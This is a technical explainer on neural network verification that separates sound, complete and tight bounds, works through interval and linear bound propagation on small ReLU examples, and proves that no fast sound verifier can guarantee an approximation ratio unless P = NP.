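# What fast neural network verifiers guarantee: sound bounds without a promise of tightness

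## The question put to a verifier, and the answers it can give

Neural network verification proves statements about what a trained network outputs over a whole set of inputs. Testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried, while a proof covers every point of a region, which usually holds infinitely many. In *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) traces the idea of proving programs correct to a 1949 paper by Alan Turing, but notes that nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat, so proofs about networks concern narrower properties that a well-behaved network ought to have. The most studied of these is robustness, which means that a small change to the input should not change the answer. Other properties are specific to one application. In *Reluplex*, for example, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that a prototype collision-avoidance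 network for unmanned aircraft always advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

The fast verifiers compute an upper bound on the network's output over the region. Their method guarantees that the bound is valid, but does not limit how far it can lie above the output's true maximum there.

### From a network to one inequality

A network here is a function from one list of numbers (pixel values, say) to another, computed in layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer usually skips the ReLU. The resulting function is piecewise linear, meaning its graph is made of flat pieces joined along creases. Each ReLU either passes its input through or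 outputs zero, so with n ReLUs there are up to 2ⁿ combinations to consider.

A classifier has one output per class and predicts the class with the largest output. Suppose an image x₀ scores 5.1 for "cat" and 3.0 for "dog". The robustness claim is that no image within distance r of x₀ changes class. If distance means the largest change to any single pixel, the images within r form a box around x₀. Call this box the input region X. Now subtract one output from the other:

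f(x) = dog(x) − cat(x).

At x₀, f is −2.1, and "dog" scores higher than "cat" only where f is positive. So the claim that no image in the box changes from cat to dog means that f(x) ≤ 0 for every x in X. With more classes, there is one such f per rival class, or a single f equal to the largest of them. The subtraction is linear, so it can be added as an extra layer, and f is still a ReLU network, with one output. We call f the violation score.

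Other properties can be written in the same form. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) defines exact verification as deciding whether the output is at most a threshold τ for every x in X. Subtracting τ from the output gives a violation score. Sign conventions differ between papers. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) subtract in the opposite order and prove f ≥ 0.

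### Two bounds and three verdicts

We write f* for the largest value f takes on X. The property holds exactly when f* ≤ 0, so computing f* would decide whether the property holds. Two numbers that are easier to compute bound f*, one from below and one from above.

An attack searches X for a bad input, typically by starting somewhere in the region and repeatedly stepping in the direction that increases f. Whatever it finds is a concrete input, and the value of f there, A, cannot exceed the maximum. A verifier works from the other side and proves that some number U is at least f*. Hence

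A ≤ f* ≤ U.

If U ≤ 0, the property is proved. If A > 0, it is refuted, and anyone can check the offending input by running the network once. If A ≤ 0 < U, the verdict is "unknown". A failed attack, however long it ran, never changes the verdict from unknown to proved. In *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018) give this limitation of attacks as their reason for wanting rigorous bounds in verification problems.

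A network with two neurons is enough to produce all three verdicts. Let the output be ReLU(x₁+x₂) + ReLU(x₁−x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1. The true maximum is 2, for instance at the input (1, 0), and suppose the attack finds that input. For a crude upper bound, note that x₁+x₂ is at most 2 and so is x₁−x₂, so the sum of the two ReLUs is at most 4. (No single input reaches 4. The first neuron needs x₂ = 1 to output 2, and the second needs x₂ = −1.) Subtracting the threshold from each number gives:

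| Property | A | f* | U | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| output never exceeds 4 | −2 | −2 | 0 | proved |
| output never exceeds 3 | −1 | −1 | 1 | unknown |
| output never exceeds 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | refuted |

The middle property is true, but the bound is too loose to prove it. The verifier therefore answers "unknown", which doesn't indicate whether the property is true or false.

Tools often print different words for these verdicts. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes VNN-LIB, the specification format used in the field's annual competition, where the answers are SAT and UNSAT. The usual query is whether any input violates the property, so UNSAT means the property holds.

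### Sound, complete and tight

People use these three words loosely, sometimes as if each implied the next.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a property proved when the property is false. It is complete if it settles every property, true or false, given enough time. Szász and colleagues word the second definition by the true properties alone: a complete verifier returns "true" for every one of them. A bound is tight if the gap U − f* is small, which makes tightness a matter of degree where the other two are yes or no. (Soundness here refers to the network as a mathematical function; rounding on real hardware can break it.)

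Soundness alone is easy to achieve. A verifier that returns U = +∞ for every network and every region is sound, because it never proves any property and so never proves a false one. On the two-neuron network its gap is infinite, and it can't settle whether the output ever exceeds 4. A finite but enormous valid bound wouldn't settle it either. So you can't tell whether a tool's bounds are useful just from knowing that it is sound.

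Szász and colleagues point out that a familiar procedure, which runs an attack and answers "true" if it finds no bad input, is complete but not sound. It gives the correct answer for every true property, because there is no bad input to find, but it can also answer "true" for a false one. For example, suppose the property is that f(x) = 1000·ReLU(1000x − 999) − 1 is never positive for x between 0 and 1. The function equals −1 up to x = 0.999 and then climbs to 999 at x = 1, so it is positive only on an interval about 0.001 wide. A hundred random samples miss that interval about nine times in ten. The procedure then answers "true", and its implied maximum of −1 is too low by 1000.

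An estimator can be tight without being sound or complete. Suppose one estimates the maximum of the two-neuron network, which is 2, to within 0.02, or one per cent. It is unsound because when it returns 1.98, it reports "output never exceeds 1.99" as proved, although the input (1, 0) gives 2. It is also incomplete because when it returns 2.02, it leaves the true statement "output never exceeds 2.01" unsettled.

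A verifier can be sound and complete without giving tight bounds, because it only has to get the sign of f* right. If f* is −5 and the verifier reaches U = −0.1, it can correctly stop there, even though the gap is 4.9.

### Certifying a distance instead of a value

Many papers study how far an input can move before the property fails, rather than what the output can be over a fixed region. The minimum adversarial distortion, r₀, is the distance from x₀ to the nearest input that violates the property.

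Attacks and certificates now bound from opposite sides. Attacks give upper bounds on r₀, because any violating input they find lies at distance r₀ or more. Certificates give lower bounds, because a verifier that proves U ≤ 0 on the box of radius r has shown that r₀ is at least r. This r is called a certified radius. In practice one searches over r by bisection, increasing it if the proof succeeds and decreasing it if the proof fails. Each successful proof remains valid even if later attempts fail.

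The two-neuron network shows the effect of a loose bound. Suppose the box is centred at the origin with radius r, and the output must stay at or below 1. The true maximum on the box is 2r, so the property holds up to r₀ = 0.5. The crude bound is 4r, so it certifies the property only up to 0.25. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) bounds the corresponding radius for real networks from below with a verifier and from above with an attack, using ten test images per dataset. For the MNIST digit classifiers with ordinary or adversarial training, the certified radius was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the distance at which the attack succeeded. These figures don't show how much of the gap is due to the verifier and how much to the attack.

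Here too, a verifier can give an answer that is always valid but useless, namely a certified radius of 0. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) call this the trivial bound in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*. They also discuss an example of tightness without soundness, the CLEVER score, which estimates r₀ with extreme value statistics. The score was close to the exact distance in their experiments on small networks, but it is still an estimate. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) likewise says that CLEVER reflects how robust different networks are but is not a certified bound.

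### Why nobody simply computes the maximum

The obstacle is computation time, and stating it takes some vocabulary from complexity theory.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. In 3-SAT, the formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c" that must all hold at once. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. For SAT, a satisfying assignment is such a proof. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. The class coNP is defined like NP, except that the "no" answers have the short proofs.

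The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP has a polynomial-time algorithm. It is open, and nearly everyone in the field expects the answer to be no. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a stronger guess that, in the worst case, 3-SAT on n variables takes time exponential in n.

The question "Does X contain an input with f(x) > 0?" is in NP because any such input proves the answer is yes and can be checked quickly. The question "Is f ≤ 0 everywhere on X?" always has the opposite answer, so it is in coNP. A polynomial-time algorithm for either question would also answer the other, which is why papers call verification NP-hard without specifying the question.

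Katz and colleagues gave the standard argument in 2017. They turn a 3-SAT formula into a network with one input per variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. For a clause with literals q₁, q₂, q₃, a small group of neurons computes 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃), which is 1 if any literal is true and 0 otherwise. The sum of these values over all clauses equals the number of clauses exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula. An algorithm that could decide whether the sum can reach the number of clauses would therefore decide 3-SAT.

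But a network's inputs are real numbers, so they can take values such as 0.5 that stand for neither true nor false. The 2017 proof tried to force each input x close to 0 or 1 by adding ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε), with ε small, and requiring the result to lie between 0 and ε. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, observed that every x between 0 and 1 meets this requirement. For example, with ε = 0.1 and x = 0.2, both terms are zero. They also found a gap in the other half of the proof, which places the problem in NP. That argument relies on guessing a violating input and running the network on it, but it doesn't show that some violating input can be written down in reasonably few digits.

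Sälzer and Lange repaired both flaws, neither of which cast doubt on the result. To show membership in NP, they guess which of each ReLU's two linear pieces is in use, which leaves a linear program that can be solved in polynomial time. They replace the faulty test on the inputs with |x − ½| − ½, which is built from two ReLUs and is zero only at 0 and 1. An extended version that Katz's group published in 2021 also corrects the input test but, according to Sälzer and Lange, does not fix the gap in the proof of membership in NP.

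They then went further and showed that depth is not the source of the difficulty. With n variables and m clauses, a single hidden layer of 2n + m ReLUs can compute

y = Σ |xᵢ − ½| − Σ ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

where the first sum runs over the variables and the second over the clauses. The first sum is at most n/2 and gets there only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. The second subtracts something for every clause that fails. So y reaches n/2 exactly when the formula is satisfiable. If it is not, and each clause uses three different variables, a short calculation shows that y stays at or below n/2 − 1. The property "y never exceeds n/2 − ½" is therefore true for the unsatisfiable formulas and false for the others, and a verifier that always settled it would be a SAT solver.

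Later work shows that the problem remains hard in several cases that might have been easier. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved hardness for two-layer networks with one output and any input region X that contains an open set, so the hardness does not depend on a special shape of X. Soltanalian's technical report shows that it does not depend on exact weights either. One-hidden-layer networks stay hard when small random noise of a fixed size is added to every weight, assuming that randomised algorithms cannot solve NP-hard problems quickly, which is slightly stronger than assuming P ≠ NP. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, showed that the problem is hard even for networks with a single number as input and only four neurons per layer, if they have many layers.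 With one neuron per layer the problem becomes easy, and the cases of two and three neurons are open.

All of these results concern the worst case. Soltanalian states that the theorem does not make typical trained networks hard to verify. Katz and colleagues proved properties of aircraft networks with 300 ReLUs each without checking anywhere near the 2³⁰⁰ cases in a naive count, though Weng and colleagues report that such a proof could take a few hours for a single input. Unless P = NP, the results rule out a verifier that is sound, complete and polynomial-time on every network. A fast, sound verifier must therefore leave some true properties unproved, returning U > 0 for them even though f* ≤ 0. NP-hardness of the exact question does not determine how far U must be from f*, since some NP-hard problems have fast algorithms with a guaranteed approximation ratio.

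## Computing a sound bound by propagation

To cover a whole box of inputs, fast verifiers pass a set of values through the layers instead of a single input. The exact set soon becomes too complicated to store, so the verifiers replace it with a larger set of a simpler shape. As long as the larger set contains every output the network can produce, its largest value is a valid upper bound U.

### Interval bound propagation

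The simplest way to propagate bounds is to keep one interval per neuron. Albarghouthi notes that interval arithmetic is older than computer science and that scientists have long used it to track how measurement errors add up. Several papers introduced it to neural network verification in 2018.

A neuron computes a weighted sum z and outputs y = ReLU(z). The upper bound on z is the sum of the largest values its terms can take, and the lower bound is the sum of the smallest. A term is largest when its input is at the top of its interval if the weight is positive, or at the bottom if the weight is negative. For example, if z = 3y₁ − 2y₂ + 1, where y₁ lies between 0 and 1 and y₂ between 2 and 5, then z is at most 3·1 − 2·2 + 1 = 0 and at least 3·0 − 2·5 + 1 = −9.

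The ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it maps the interval [l, u] to [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)]. Here [−9, 0] becomes [0, 0], which proves that this neuron outputs zero on the entire region.

Suppose a program stores each interval as a midpoint and a half-width. It gets the new midpoints by multiplying the old ones by the weight matrix and adding the constants. It gets the new half-widths by multiplying the old ones by the matrix of absolute weights. Bounding the output over the whole box therefore takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

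For the two-neuron network f = ReLU(x₁+x₂) + ReLU(x₁−x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1, these rules reproduce the crude bound U = 4, while the true maximum is 2.

Both interval rules are exact for a single neuron. The sum x₁+x₂ takes every value between −2 and 2, and so does x₁−x₂. Interval arithmetic loses precision at the end, when it adds the two outputs as if they could vary independently, although raising x₂ increases x₁+x₂ and decreases x₁−x₂. Albarghouthi gives a starker example, a network that adds x to −x. Its output is always 0, but for x between 0 and 1 the intervals give [−1, 1].

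The error from ignoring this dependence between neurons compounds with depth. Consider a layer that turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₁+x₂, x₁−x₂), plus constants large enough to keep every ReLU's input positive, so that the ReLUs change nothing. Two such layers in a row double each input, apart from the constants, but the computed intervals double in width at each layer and so quadruple over the pair. After ten pairs, the intervals are 1,024 times too wide.

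Some of the loss of tightness is avoidable. Suppose a classifier's "dog" score is 3y and its "cat" score is 2y, with y between 0 and 1. Bounding the scores separately gives dog − cat ≤ 3 − 0 = 3, while subtracting the weights first gives dog − cat = y ≤ 1. Weng and colleagues recommend folding the subtraction into the last layer, which requires no extra computation.

### Linear bound propagation

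A verifier can track how neurons depend on each other by propagating linear functions of the input instead of plain numbers. Fast-Lin, from Weng and colleagues, and CROWN both work this way. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* introduced CROWN as a generalisation of Fast-Lin. DeepPoly, from another group, is closely related. All three run the same procedure and differ mainly in one free choice, the slope of a line.

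The verifier classifies each ReLU neuron using an interval [l, u] that contains its input z for all x in the box. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is active and y = z. If u ≤ 0, it is inactive and y = 0. In both cases the neuron is linear over the box, so it can be represented exactly. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable.

**Enclose each unstable neuron between two lines.** For z between l and u,

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

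The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). Since the graph bends upwards, it never rises above that line. The lower line passes through the origin with slope α. It lies at or below z for positive z because α ≤ 1, and at or below 0 for negative z because α ≥ 0.

The upper line and the graph enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). This is the triangle relaxation, the smallest convex region that contains the graph. Its area is u|l|/2, so a neuron whose interval extends far on both sides of zero has a large triangle. A single lower line can't follow both lower sides of the triangle, so it fits at least one of them loosely.

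**Substitute backwards.** The output is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer, f = Σ wⱼyⱼ + b. To get an upper bound, replace yⱼ by its upper line if wⱼ is positive and by its lower line if wⱼ is negative. The result is linear in the z values of that layer. Those are weighted sums of the y values one layer earlier, so collect the coefficients and repeat, looking at the sign of each new coefficient. When the substitution reaches the input, it has produced a linear function with

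f(x) ≤ a·x + c for every x in the box.

Each input can be chosen separately within the box, so the linear bound a·x + c is largest when inputs with positive coefficients are at the top of their ranges and those with negative coefficients are at the bottom. For a box of radius r around x₀, the maximum is U = a·x₀ + c + r Σ|aᵢ|, which can be computed without optimisation software.

The procedure must compute the intervals [l, u] before it can draw any lines. In the first hidden layer, every z is a linear function of the input, so the procedure can compute its range over the box exactly. For the second layer, it treats each neuron as the output and substitutes back through the first layer. It repeats this for each later layer until it reaches the network's actual output. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* gives a total of O(m²n³) operations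 for m layers of n neurons each. In its experiments on one processor core, CROWN took about 4 seconds per image for an MNIST digit classifier with four layers of 1,024 neurons, and 17 to 22 seconds for a seven-layer classifier of small photographs.

The substitution also works for other activation functions, because it needs only two valid lines per neuron, one above the function and one below. For example, where a sigmoid curves downwards, any tangent lies above it and the chord between the end points lies below it. In the same paper's experiments, certifying networks with such functions took about 20% longer than certifying ReLU networks.

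### The two-neuron example in full

Let z₁ = x₁+x₂ and z₂ = x₁−x₂. Both range over [−2, 2], so both neurons are unstable, and the upper line for each is 2(z + 2)/4 = z/2 + 1. Both have weight 1 in the output, which is positive, so the upper bound uses only upper lines:

f ≤ (x₁+x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁−x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2.

The two x₂ terms cancel, which cannot happen in interval arithmetic. The largest value of x₁ + 2 on the box is 3, so U = 3.

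The true maximum is 2. Because f is a sum of convex functions, it reaches its maximum at a corner of the box. It equals 2 at (1, 1) and (1, −1), and 0 at the other two corners.

No choice of slopes improves on 3, because α affects only the lower lines, which the calculation didn't use. A linear program, which is an exact optimisation over linear constraints, also gives 3. With both full triangles as constraints, it maximises y₁ + y₂ subject to each pair (z, y) lying in its triangle. At x = (1, 0), both z values are 1, and the upper lines allow both outputs to be 1.5, for a total of 3. Each neuron in the real network outputs 1 at that input, so each triangle allows an error of 0.5.

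The linear bound proves the statement "the output never exceeds 3", which intervals left unknown. The statement "the output never exceeds 2.5" is also true but remains "unknown", because its violation score has f* = −0.5 and U = 0.5. For a box of radius r around the origin and an output limit of 1, the linear bound is 3r, so it certifies a radius of 1/3. Intervals certify 1/4, and the true distance is 1/2.

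Unlike the interval error, the remaining error comes from unstable neurons, where the triangle contains points that the ReLU can't produce. Linear bounds keep the dependence between neurons as long as the neurons are linear, so they are exact on the twenty-layer network above. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* places interval propagation, Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly in one framework and shows that, given the same intervals for the neurons, none of them can give a tighter bound than the linear program over the triangles. Getting a bound below 3 here requires relaxing both neurons together or splitting the box into cases. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on one widely used tool, describes splitting as the step to take whenever the first bound is inconclusive.

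In a deeper network, these errors compound. An upper bound that is too high in one layer widens the intervals in the next, which makes some stable neurons look unstable and enlarges the triangles of the neurons that are actually unstable.

### Choosing the lower slopes

The slopes matter as soon as some weight is negative. Change the plus sign in the example to a minus, so that the output is ReLU(x₁+x₂) − ReLU(x₁−x₂). Its true maximum is 2, at (1, 1). The first neuron still contributes its upper line, but the second now contributes its lower line with a minus sign:

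f ≤ (x₁+x₂)/2 + 1 − α(x₁−x₂) = (½ − α)x₁ + (½ + α)x₂ + 1.

On the box, the maximum is |½ − α| + ½ + α + 1, which equals 2 for any α up to ½ and 2α + 1 for larger α. A slope of 1 gives U = 3, and a slope of ½ gives the exact answer, U = 2.

Fast-Lin chooses α so that the lower line is parallel to the upper one, which gives α = u/(u − l), or ½ here. CROWN minimizes the area between the lower line and the ReLU by setting α to 1 if u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise. In this example u = |l|, so CROWN sets α to 1, which gives the worse bound.

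| Method | Sum of the two neurons (true maximum 2) | Difference of the two neurons (true maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 4 | 2 |
| Fast-Lin, α = ½ | 3 | 2 |
| CROWN's rule, α = 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Best α | 3 | 2 |
| Linear program over both triangles | 3 | 2 |

Even plain intervals give a tighter bound on the difference than CROWN's rule. A verifier can run both and keep the smaller upper bound, since both are valid. *Fastened CROWN* (2019) explains why no rule based on a single neuron can determine which lower line gives the tightest output bound. Every lower line with a slope between 0 and 1 is as tight as possible, in that no other valid line lies above it everywhere, and tighter lines at the neurons can sometimes lead to a looser bound at the output.

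Still, CROWN's rule works well on average. On the two large MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers in the paper that introduced it, CROWN certified radii 19 to 26% larger than Fast-Lin's but took roughly twice the computing time.

A better approach is to choose the slopes by their effect on the output bound. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) treats every α as an adjustable parameter, a method known as α-CROWN. U is then a function of the slopes, and a program can reduce it by gradient descent, moving any slope that leaves [0, 1] back to the nearest end. To tighten a lower bound, the program increases it by gradient ascent. In the difference example, suppose α starts at 1 and the step size is 0.1. The gradient is 2, so α goes to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and U goes from 3 to 2.6, 2.2 and 2.

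The compact version in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) first runs interval propagation to get a starting interval for every neuron, then alternates between computing the linear bounds and adjusting the slopes. Each adjustment requires another backward pass through the network. With no adjustments, and slopes fixed at 0 or 1, the procedure is DeepPoly. Any slopes in the allowed range give a valid bound, so the procedure can stop after any number of steps. Gradient descent may not reach the best slopes, in which case U is larger than necessary but still valid.

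If the neurons' intervals stay fixed, the best possible slopes only match the bound from the linear program over the triangles. But those intervals also depend on slopes in earlier layers. Xu and colleagues optimise the slopes and intervals together, which shrinks the triangles. A linear program can't do this, because treating the interval ends as unknowns would make the problem non-linear. In one example they plot, the linear program built on the initial intervals gave a much tighter bound at first, but the optimised slopes soon produced a better one. Rebuilding the linear program with the improved intervals tightened the bound only slightly more. They report that their method takes one or two orders of magnitude less computation than solving the linear program.

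Bound propagation is still the basis of the leading tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that α,β-CROWN won the field's annual contest. Its developers describe it as linear bound propagation with optimised slopes, combined with case splitting. The contest's scoring treats an incorrect answer as a much worse failure than "unknown". A correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none, and an incorrect answer loses 150.

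### Why the bound is valid, and what the proof leaves open

We prove layer by layer that, when the network runs on any input x in the box, every neuron's z lies inside the interval computed for it.

In the first hidden layer, the claim holds because the interval is the exact range of z over the box. Now suppose it holds for all layers before layer k. Then each earlier neuron's z is inside its interval, where both of its lines are valid, so its output y lies between them. For a neuron in layer k, backward substitution replaces each y with its upper line where its coefficient is positive and its lower line where its coefficient is negative. Each replacement can only increase the expression or leave it unchanged, since multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality. This gives z ≤ a·x + c, and the computed u is the maximum of a·x + c over the box, so z ≤ u. The same argument with the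 two kinds of line exchanged proves the lower bound l, so the claim holds for layer k as well.

The output is the last neuron in this chain, so f(x) ≤ U. Since x could be any point in the box, f* ≤ U.

The induction is shorter for plain intervals. If every y in one layer lies in its interval, then each term of the next weighted sum lies between its minimum and maximum, so the sum lies between the sum of the minimums and the sum of the maximums. The ReLU preserves order, so applying it to both bounds gives an interval that contains the next layer's y.

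What the argument establishes is this. For every ReLU network, every box and every choice of slopes between 0 and 1, the procedure returns a number U with f* ≤ U, after a number of operations that is polynomial in the size of the network. (The proof assumes exact arithmetic.)

Each replacement in the induction leaves the expression at least as large as before, but no step limits how much larger it can get. A guarantee of tightness would need an upper bound on U in terms of f*, such as U ≤ f* + 1 or U ≤ 2f*, and the induction doesn't produce one.

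The upper line is highest above the ReLU at z = 0, where the difference is u|l|/(u − l). For a particular network with one hidden layer and only positive output weights, the gap U − f* is therefore at most the sum of w·u|l|/(u − l) over the unstable neurons. For the two-neuron network this sum is 2, and the actual gap is 1. But the sum depends on the weights and the box, and no constant bounds it for all networks. Multiplying both output weights by 1,000 increases the actual gap to 1,000.

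The main theorem of Weng and colleagues gives one linear function below the network's output and another above it, but doesn't limit the gap between them. They therefore had to measure tightness by experiment. On two small MNIST classifiers with 20 neurons per layer, they compared the radii certified by Fast-Lin with the exact distances computed by Reluplex, averaged over 100 images. The certified radius was 0.031 and the exact distance 0.078 for the two-layer network, compared with 0.023 and 0.068 for the three-layer network. The ratio of exact distance to certified radius thus rose from about 2.5 to about 3 with the extra layer.

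## Why no efficient bound can promise a ratio

The lack of any limit on U − f* might only be a weakness of bound propagation, since NP-hardness alone doesn't rule out a fast method with such a limit. For example, it is NP-hard to find the smallest set of nodes that touches every edge of a graph, but a simple fast method finds a set at most twice that size. It repeatedly picks an edge that its set doesn't touch yet and adds both ends, until every edge is touched. The picked edges share no nodes, so even the smallest set must contain at least one end of each.

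The corresponding guarantee for a verifier would be U ≤ 2f*, or even U ≤ 1000f*, on every network with f* ≥ 0. Unless P = NP, no sound polynomial-time verifier can provide such a guarantee, however large the factor.

### Two identical neurons

Some looseness has nothing to do with complexity theory. Take one input x between −1 and 1, feed it to two identical neurons, and subtract one output from the other:

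f(x) = ReLU(kx) − ReLU(kx), with k > 0.

This is 0 for every x, so f* = 0. Each neuron's input z = kx ranges over [−k, k], so both neurons are unstable, and the upper line of each triangle is (z + k)/2. The triangle relaxation lets the two outputs differ, as long as each lies in its own triangle. At x = 0, the first output can therefore be k/2 while the second is 0. The difference is no larger at any other x, so the best bound from the two triangles is U = k/2, which is 1 when k = 2 and 1,000,000 when k = 2,000,000.

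The faster methods do no better. Interval propagation gives k. Linear bound propagation gives k/2 if the lower line has slope ½, and k under CROWN's rule, which sets the slope to 1 here.

The ratio U/f* is undefined because f* = 0, but adding 1 to the output makes the true maximum 1 and the bound 1 + k/2. The ratio is then 1 + k/2, which exceeds any ratio promised for the triangle relaxation when k is large enough.

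This network is easy to simplify. A program can merge neurons with the same incoming weights and add their outgoing weights, which are 1 and −1 here, leaving a network that plainly computes 0. It can also merge scaled copies, because ReLU(2z) = 2ReLU(z).

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) reviews what is known about recognising networks that output zero for every input. A polynomial-time algorithm can do this for networks with one hidden layer, but the problem is NP-hard for networks with two. Unless P = NP, then, no fast repair of this kind can catch every network that always outputs zero.

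### A network whose maximum answers a SAT question

To rule out every fast method at once, we need networks whose maximum is hard to estimate even roughly. The one-hidden-layer network of Sälzer and Lange isn't enough. For a formula with 100 variables, its maximum is either 50 or at most 49, depending on whether the formula is satisfiable, so only a bound within about 2% of the true maximum would distinguish the two cases. We want a network whose maximum is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

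As in the earlier reductions, each variable gets one input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The literal "a" has the value x of its input, and "not a" has the value 1 − x. For each clause c, one neuron computes

v_c = ReLU(1 − the sum of the clause's literals).

If all inputs are 0 or 1, v_c is 0 when the clause holds and 1 when it fails. For inputs in between, the network adds a penalty min(xᵢ, 1 − xᵢ), the distance from xᵢ to the nearer of 0 and 1. The output is

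f(x) = ReLU(1 − Σ v_c − Σ min(xᵢ, 1 − xᵢ)).

On the box, min(x, 1 − x) equals x − ReLU(2x − 1), so this is an ordinary ReLU network with two hidden layers, and its size is proportional to the formula's. We can assume that no clause contains a variable twice, because deleting a repeated literal doesn't change when the clause holds, and we can drop any clause that contains both "a" and "not a", since it always holds.

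**If the formula is satisfiable, f* = 1.** Neither penalty is negative, so f never exceeds 1. At a satisfying assignment, every clause holds and every input is 0 or 1, so both penalties are 0 and f = 1.

**If the formula is unsatisfiable, f* = 0.** Take any x in the box and round each input to the nearer of 0 and 1 (0.5 can go either way). The total distance moved, D, equals Σ min(xᵢ, 1 − xᵢ), which is the second penalty at x.

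The rounded point is a Boolean assignment, so it fails some clause c, and v_c is 1 there. Moving from the rounded point back to x changes the sum of the clause's literals by at most the total distance its variables move, which is at most D. A ReLU never enlarges a change, so v_c is at least 1 − D at x. The two penalties therefore sum to at least (1 − D) + D = 1, so the input to the final ReLU is at most 0 and f(x) = 0. Since x was any point in the box, f* = 0.

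For instance, x = (0.9, 0.2, 0.6) rounds to (1, 0, 1), which changes the coordinates by a total of 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.7. Suppose the rounded point violates the clause "not a, or b, or not c". At x, the clause's literals have values 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, so v_c = 0.3. The penalties from this clause and the rounding add up to 1.

Suppose that a polynomial-time verifier guarantees f* ≤ U ≤ ρf* on every network with f* ≥ 0, for some finite ρ. We could then build the network from a formula in polynomial time and run the verifier on it. If the formula is unsatisfiable, U is at most ρ·0 = 0. If it is satisfiable, U is at least 1. U is therefore positive exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so the verifier would decide SAT in polynomial time, and P = NP. The argument holds for any finite ρ, even one that grows with the network, say as 2ⁿ.

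This may look like a trick that depends on multiplying by zero. It doesn't. Take ρ = 1000 and add 0.001 to the output, so that the maximum is either 0.001 or 1.001 and always positive. In the unsatisfiable case, the promise forces U to be at most 1. In the satisfiable case, soundness forces U to be at least 1.001. For a ratio of a million, adding a millionth works the same way. (The distance between the two cases also restricts promises about the difference U − f*, though multiplying all outputs by a constant changes a difference and leaves a ratio alone.)

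Certifying a distance instead of a value doesn't help either. To show this, we centre the boxes at the point where every input is ½, and clip each input to between 0 and 1 with ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) before it enters the SAT network. We then add ReLU(|x₁ − ½| − R) to the output. This term is positive only when x₁ is more than R away from ½.

If the formula is satisfiable, some corner at distance ½ violates f ≤ 0, so the true radius r₀ is at most ½. If it is unsatisfiable, the SAT part is zero everywhere and r₀ = R. With R = ρ, a sound verifier that always certified a radius of at least r₀/ρ would certify at least 1 if the formula is unsatisfiable and at most ½ if it is satisfiable. A verifier with a promised ratio for radii could therefore also decide SAT.

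If a fast method is reported to achieve a guaranteed ratio, then either the guarantee therefore covers only some class of networks, or the method isn't sound, or it isn't polynomial-time in the worst case.

### A loose bound on an easy problem

One might guess that the triangle relaxation does badly on SAT networks because SAT is hard. A formula with two variables and four clauses shows otherwise:

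(a or b), (a or not b), (not a or b), (not a or not b).

Each of the four assignments fails exactly one clause, so the formula is unsatisfiable and f is 0 on the whole box. The four clause neurons compute ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁), ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

When both inputs are ½, all four clause neurons receive 0 and output 0. Each input is ½ away from the nearer of 0 and 1, so the two distances add up to 1. The final ReLU then receives 0.

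The triangles allow distances that the network can't produce. The network computes each distance as x − ReLU(2x − 1). The input of that ReLU ranges over [−1, 1], so the upper line of its triangle is ((2x − 1) + 1)/2 = x. At x = ½ the ReLU outputs 0 and the distance is ½, but the triangle also allows an output of ½, which would make the distance 0.

| At x = (½, ½) | True value | Value the triangles allow |
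|---|---|---|
| each clause neuron | 0 | 0 |
| each distance to 0 or 1 | ½ | 0 |
| output f | 0 | 1 |

So U is at least 1. If the final neuron's interval is computed from the same triangles, U is exactly 1, because neither kind of penalty can be negative inside them. The true maximum is 0, so U is not within any finite factor of it.

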